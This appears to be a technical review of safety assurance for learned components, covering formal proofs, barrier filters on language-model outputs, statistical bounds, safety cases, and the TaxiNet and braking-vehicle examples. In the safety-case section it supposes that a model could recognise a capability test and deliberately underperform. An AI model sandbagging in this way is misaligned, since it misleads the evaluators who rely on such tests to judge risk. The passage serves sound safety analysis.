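### What verifiers can prove about transformers and generated code

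Direct proofs about transformers cover much smaller networks than those in use. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition. The properties that the competition tested were also much simpler than "never helps with a crime", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

Verifying the code that a model writes is more practical, because a program has a precise meaning and often a precise purpose. For example, if a language model wrote the braking guard, a verifier could prove that the commanded speed never exceeds 2·max(0, m − 1), where m is the sensor reading. The proof would not depend on the model's size or its reasons for writing the code. The engineer would still have to choose the right property, and the proof would cover only that program.

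### Barrier filters for generated text

If a barrier filter works on the text itself, the state is the text so far and the command is the next token. The dynamics are known exactly, because each step adds that token to the text. The filter can reject any token that would take the text out of the safe set.

Other filters work inside the network. In a transformer, each layer adds a correction to a list of numbers z that represents the text. If depth in the network stands for time, the layers resemble the system dz/dt = F(z), and the filter can add a term u to keep z in the safe set. The barrier function h(z) could be a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's score for z.

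*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to keep the state away from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an ordinary barrier filter could allow a score of 0.499, which leaves almost no room for modelling errors. The paper's filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of a chosen margin. Keeping this function finite keeps the state on the safe side of the margin.

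The state provably never violates the margin if it starts in a suitable position and the network and classifier meet conditions that ensure a permitted push always exists. For example, if the classifier's score didn't respond to any small change in z, no small push could lower it. So far the evidence consists of simulations on a small transformer.

The guarantee covers only the classifier's score, which may not reflect real harm. For the braking vehicle, distance to the wall is what matters, and the uncertainty is in how the vehicle moves. With text, we know how each new token changes the sequence but are unsure whether the score measures harm. A toxicity classifier may give a low score to polite, accurate instructions for making a poison, and a filter that enforces the score perfectly would let them through.

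The filter may also make the classifier less reliable. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5% of those. If the filter turned every detected case into a harmless response, one in 20,000 would still be harmful. But the filter changes the state only enough to lower the score, so some detected cases may become harmful responses that the classifier misses. The miss rate therefore has to be measured on filtered text. A larger margin may help with small errors in the score, but not with a kind of harm the classifier never learned to detect.

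### The evidence in safety cases

Developers can combine these methods in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the traditional form fits language models badly. Engineers design an aircraft system to a specification and can list most of its possible failures in advance, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. The company that uses a model also may not control it, because the supplier can update it without notice.

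Lee and colleagues sort the evidence for AI safety cases into seven categories: empirical results, operational data, comparisons, expert judgement, model-based evidence, evidence about internal mechanisms, and formal methods. Statistical estimates can contribute to several of these. Control theory has no category of its own, although a barrier certificate could count as formal evidence.

In practice, safety assessments of large language models rely heavily on behavioural tests. Lee and colleagues describe a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The template relies on capability tests because nobody can yet derive such a conclusion from the model's weights. Angell and colleagues cite 2025 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of extensive red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour before release.

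A developer may also argue that a new system is no riskier than the people or software it replaces, which avoids having to define an acceptable level of harm. But Lee and colleagues point out that the existing system often had no formal certification, so matching it doesn't show that either is safe.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is attractive because it needs no detailed account of how people would misuse the model. However, the argument depends on the tests bringing out the model's full ability. A model that recognises a capability test and deliberately performs badly would produce the same results as one that can't do the task.

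## Which problems each family suits

All three families suit language models badly, but most learned components in cars and aircraft have narrower tasks, and some methods suit those tasks much better than others. In a 2018 review, Borg and colleagues made an early attempt to match methods to problems by linking each category of solution to the kinds of challenge that papers had proposed it for. Among the challenges, transparency had the most links, followed by state-space explosion. Requirements specification and systems engineering had none, which they took to indicate a research gap.

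They also asked the practitioners in their survey to comment on the mapping. Sixteen of the 49 did. Eight said the mapping did not match their expectations, and seven said it did.

The gap may partly result from the review's exclusion rules. The reviewers left out papers on requirements engineering or software architecture that did not target verification, validation or safety analysis, which is where one would look for such solutions. They did not completely neglect the subject, since they discuss Taylor's advice on requirements for neural networks.

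### Filling the two gaps

Pai's later work on the airport braking system that looks for no-entry signs addresses both gaps most clearly. It starts from the harm to avoid and works down to the network. Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects once in 1,000 flight hours. The work uses a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause a larger one, to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. The learned component is allowed to fail to confirm a sign in at most 4 flights out of 10,000. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so the target for each sign is half that, or 2 failures in 10,000.

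The rest of the system determines how many images the network gets. An aircraft taxiing at 15.4 metres per second needs about 66 metres for the pilot's three-second reaction and for braking. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, about 1.2 seconds remain to confirm it, and the system uses 12 images. If six detections confirm a sign, the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images, and Pai sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin. An earlier study of the same system allowed 19%, with five detections confirming a sign. By Pai's formula, a system with those settings would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

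This method produces a requirement for the network and connects it to the brakes, the pilot and the alert. However, it covers only missed signs. Pai leaves false alarms for later and acknowledges that omitting them makes the current requirements too optimistic.

An engineer can also derive a requirement without probabilities. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position and heading relative to a taxiway's centre line. The analysis allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, then searches for assumptions about them that would keep the aircraft safe.

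For the braking controller, the corresponding assumption is that the sensor never reports more than twice the true distance when the wall is less than 5 metres away. At 5 metres or more, any reading is safe for the next step, because the vehicle never travels more than 5 metres in half a second. An engineer can test a sensor against this rule without defining what a wall looks like.

Such work has narrowed the gaps but not closed them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares four case studies, including a robot that grasps space debris. The robot's engineers wrote formal requirements, proved properties of the software, monitored it while it ran and injected faults. They still lack a good way to show that simulation results hold on hardware. The open problems for a fire-fighting drone, another of the cases, include uncertain perception and approval to operate.

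### Matching methods to problems

| Problem | Suitable family | What it needs | What it returns | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations of an input | Formal methods, or randomized smoothing for large networks | The network and a maximum size of change | A guarantee that the answer stays the same | The answer may be wrong to begin with |
| Low-dimensional decision networks | Formal methods | Properties over physical ranges, limits on how the system moves | A proof for every case in those ranges | The real system exceeds the limits |
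| Camera perception | Probabilistic methods | Labelled images from each operating condition | Error rates or prediction intervals | Conditions change |
| Closed-loop motion | Control theory, with formal checks | A model of the dynamics, including delays | A safe set, or a bound on the chance of leaving it | The model is wrong, or the search fails |
| Controllers that keep learning | Control theory, mainly run-time guards | A trusted measurement and a safe fallback | Safety whatever the network learns | The measurement is wrong |
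| Rare operational failures | Probabilistic methods, with test-case design to find failures | Long exposure or a validated simulator | An upper bound on the failure rate | Too little data for strict targets |
| Missing specifications | None fully, though probabilistic methods help most | Training data or people's judgements | A warning about unfamiliar inputs, or an error rate | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |

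Formal methods suit problems with small perturbations, as long as the network is not too large. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) says the main limitation of solver-based checks is that they scale poorly with the network and its inputs. Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks.

For small decision networks, a proof can cover complete encounters between aircraft. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) bounded the networks' outputs with verifiers such as Reluplex, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. They proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical advice were safe as long as the aircraft's motion stayed within set limits. When they relaxed those limits, some encounters became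 potentially unsafe.

Systems that rely on cameras are much harder to verify. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* that proofs about the closed loop become intractable when the inputs are images. Sampling still works, and *SAVER* (2024) describes a sampling-based verification tool and applies it to TaxiNet, with random noise added to every pixel that TaxiNet receives. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centre line and taxis 100 metres. The samples did not support the claim that it would end within 1 metre of the line with at least 90% probability.

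A neural network's error rate in sunshine may not hold in rain. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds a separate statistical model of the network's errors for each environmental condition. This helps if the engineer has listed the conditions and collected enough images for each, but the models don't cover conditions missing from the list.

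Certificates suit closed-loop motion because they avoid following the system step by step, which can be very slow. Zhi and colleagues cite an earlier verification method that could take 50 minutes to cover seven steps.

If a controller keeps learning, a proof about its current weights may no longer apply once they change. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) recommends checking fixed components once, at design time, and adaptive ones while they run. A guard whose proof uses no property of the network fits this advice well, because changes to the weights don't invalidate the proof.

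Dealing with rare failures requires both finding them and estimating how often they occur. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to search for runs in which TaxiNet failed. They traced distinct failure cases to their causes and eliminated several by retraining the network. This improved the system but didn't provide a failure rate, which takes many hours of operation to estimate. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* cites an estimate that verifying an autonomous controller by traditional means could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

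Where nobody can write the specification, the available checks use data instead. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes this as a move from behaviour-based to data-based verification. Data-based verification has the same weakness as a safety cage. The requirement derived for the braking sensor suggests that, when possible, it is better to specify the motion of the whole system and derive the component's requirement from that.

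### A statistical bound inside a safety filter

The braking controller can use all three families together. Suppose that an engineer has used conformal prediction to find a margin q, and that the sensor overestimates the distance by more than q with probability 0.001 at each reading. Only overestimates matter here, because an underestimate makes the vehicle slower. A guard subtracts the margin from the reading m and limits the speed to

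u = min(f(m), 2·max(0, m − q))

This is the earlier guard with q in place of the full metre. Its proof still holds for any network f whenever the overestimate is at most q, so the remaining risk comes from readings where the overestimate exceeds q.

One minute contains 120 readings. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that the margin fails at some point during the minute is therefore at most

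120 × 0.001 = 0.12

If a margin works 99.9% of the time, the engineer can guarantee safety for a one-minute run with a probability of only 88%. The corresponding 12% bound on failure is not especially pessimistic, since independent failures would give 11.3%. Large errors far from the wall are harmless, but this helps little because the vehicle spends most of the minute close to it.

With the union bound, a 99% guarantee for the whole minute requires a failure probability of about 1 in 12,000 per reading, and calibrating for that takes at least 11,999 separate approaches. If the engineer instead bounds the whole trajectory, scoring each approach by its largest overestimate, 99 approaches are enough for the same guarantee.

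Because the guard changes how the vehicle moves, the engineer should then check q on new approaches driven with the finished guard. If none of 299 such approaches contains an overestimate above q, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the margin fails in at most 1% of approaches.

The engineer could get the same figure by driving 299 approaches without any such analysis and counting crashes. The combined argument is still worth having, because it shows which part to improve if the result is too weak. It also survives retraining, provided that the sensor's errors do not depend on how the new network drives. (A cheaper improvement would be to park the vehicle after ten readings, which reduces the original union bound from 12% to 1%.)

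### Which evidence should carry the burden

Researchers disagree about whether a safety argument should rest mainly on proof, on statistics or on enforcement at run time.

The best argument for proof is that the dangerous cases may be ones nobody has tested. Julian and Kochenderfer note that simulations evaluate only a finite number of encounters, so they can't guarantee that a network behaves correctly in every possible encounter. Testing is also infeasible when the target is very strict. However, a proof covers only a model of the world and a property that someone managed to write down.

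Dong and colleagues make the best case for statistical methods. Some risk is acceptable in every practical application, so nobody needs a proof that no failure exists. Such a proof is also usually unattainable, because a large network is almost never robust to every possible change of every input. A verifier that finds one counterexample reports the same result whether failures are common or extremely rare, while a failure probability shows how common they are. This argument is convincing for moderate safety targets but less so for strict ones, where there isn't enough data to show that the target is met. Statistical methods also always require the engineer to know how often each kind of input occurs in use.

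The argument for enforcement is that engineers can apply it now. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes so many obstacles to assurance at design time that it turns to surrounding the learned component with monitors and simple controllers. *Safe AI* (2022) adds that run-time monitoring, unlike testing and symbolic verification, needs no adaptation to neural networks. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) claims that a learned model needs a monitor because it can't achieve the required statistical guarantee on its own. It also concedes that a monitor strict enough to reject every input would keep the system safe but make it useless.

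Enforcement is best suited to problems where a trusted sensor measures what matters and a safe fallback exists. Even then, much of the evidence for safety has to come from proof and statistics. The braking guard, for example, needs a short proof that it works and a statistical test to support its margin. If the guard itself relies on a camera and a network, most of the evidence has to be statistical, whatever the architecture. Proof can provide most of the evidence for small networks with physical inputs, such as those for collision avoidance.

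The approaches also support each other. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* suggests turning a proof's assumptions into run-time guards, so that the system takes a fail-safe action when an input violates them. However, *Safe AI* reports that there is no systematic understanding yet of how design-time and run-time techniques can work together.

### What each part contributes in practice

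Dong and colleagues published a framework for a full safety case and applied it to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They use a systematic hazard study to identify what could go wrong, and a fault tree to convert the system's safety target into a limit for the learned classifier. To estimate the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong, they combine an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs, with evidence about how often the classifier fails on small variations of an input.

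Suppose that 90% of images come from clear weather, where the classifier gets 0.1% wrong, and 10% from fog, where it gets 2% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. In this way, robustness results that otherwise apply only near certain images contribute to a claim about the classifier in use. The estimate does not cover what happens to the vehicle after an error.

Păsăreanu and colleagues addressed that question for TaxiNet. Their combined analysis shows clearly what each method adds, but it is not a full safety case because it contains no hazard study or argument for accepting the remaining risk.

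The statistical part replaces the camera and the 24-layer network with a table of error rates, measured on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 67.5% of images as straight and 30.4% as a left turn. The formal part combines the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. A model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line.

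The third part is a run-time guard that looks for neuron values associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. The last row of the table below follows from the published error rates and model.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position classified correctly | 62% | 66% |
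| Heading classified correctly | 70% | 76% |
| Chance of turning too far within two steering decisions | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The guard more than halves the chance of an early failure, although it is a fairly poor detector of errors. It lets through about two thirds of the images with a wrong heading (2,190 of 3,333) and rejects 11% of those with a correct one. Model checking shows that this modest improvement in perception has a larger effect on the aircraft. The absolute probabilities are less informative, because the model has only three headings and counts two wrong turns in the same direction as a failure.

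The analysis also shows how hard it is to keep a statistical guarantee through a whole calculation. When Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the error rates as exact, the model checker handled 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. Once they allowed for sampling error by calculating confidence intervals, it could not get beyond four steps in two hours. Even those intervals left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 1 in 700.

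They also assumed that the images represent future use and that conditions stay the same. The guard's very low stopping rate depends on images failing the check independently. If each has a 17.9% chance of failing, ten failures in a row happen about once in 30 million attempts, but a dirty lens could cause all ten at once.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses changes in operating conditions. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee, and then checks whether the guarantee holds in the environment where the system will operate. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) addresses safety documentation. Developers often keep design-time and run-time evidence separate, which makes the safety argument hard to maintain as the system changes. The paper converts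 a model checker's properties and results into a structured safety argument, using the example of a robot that inspects radiation levels at a nuclear site.
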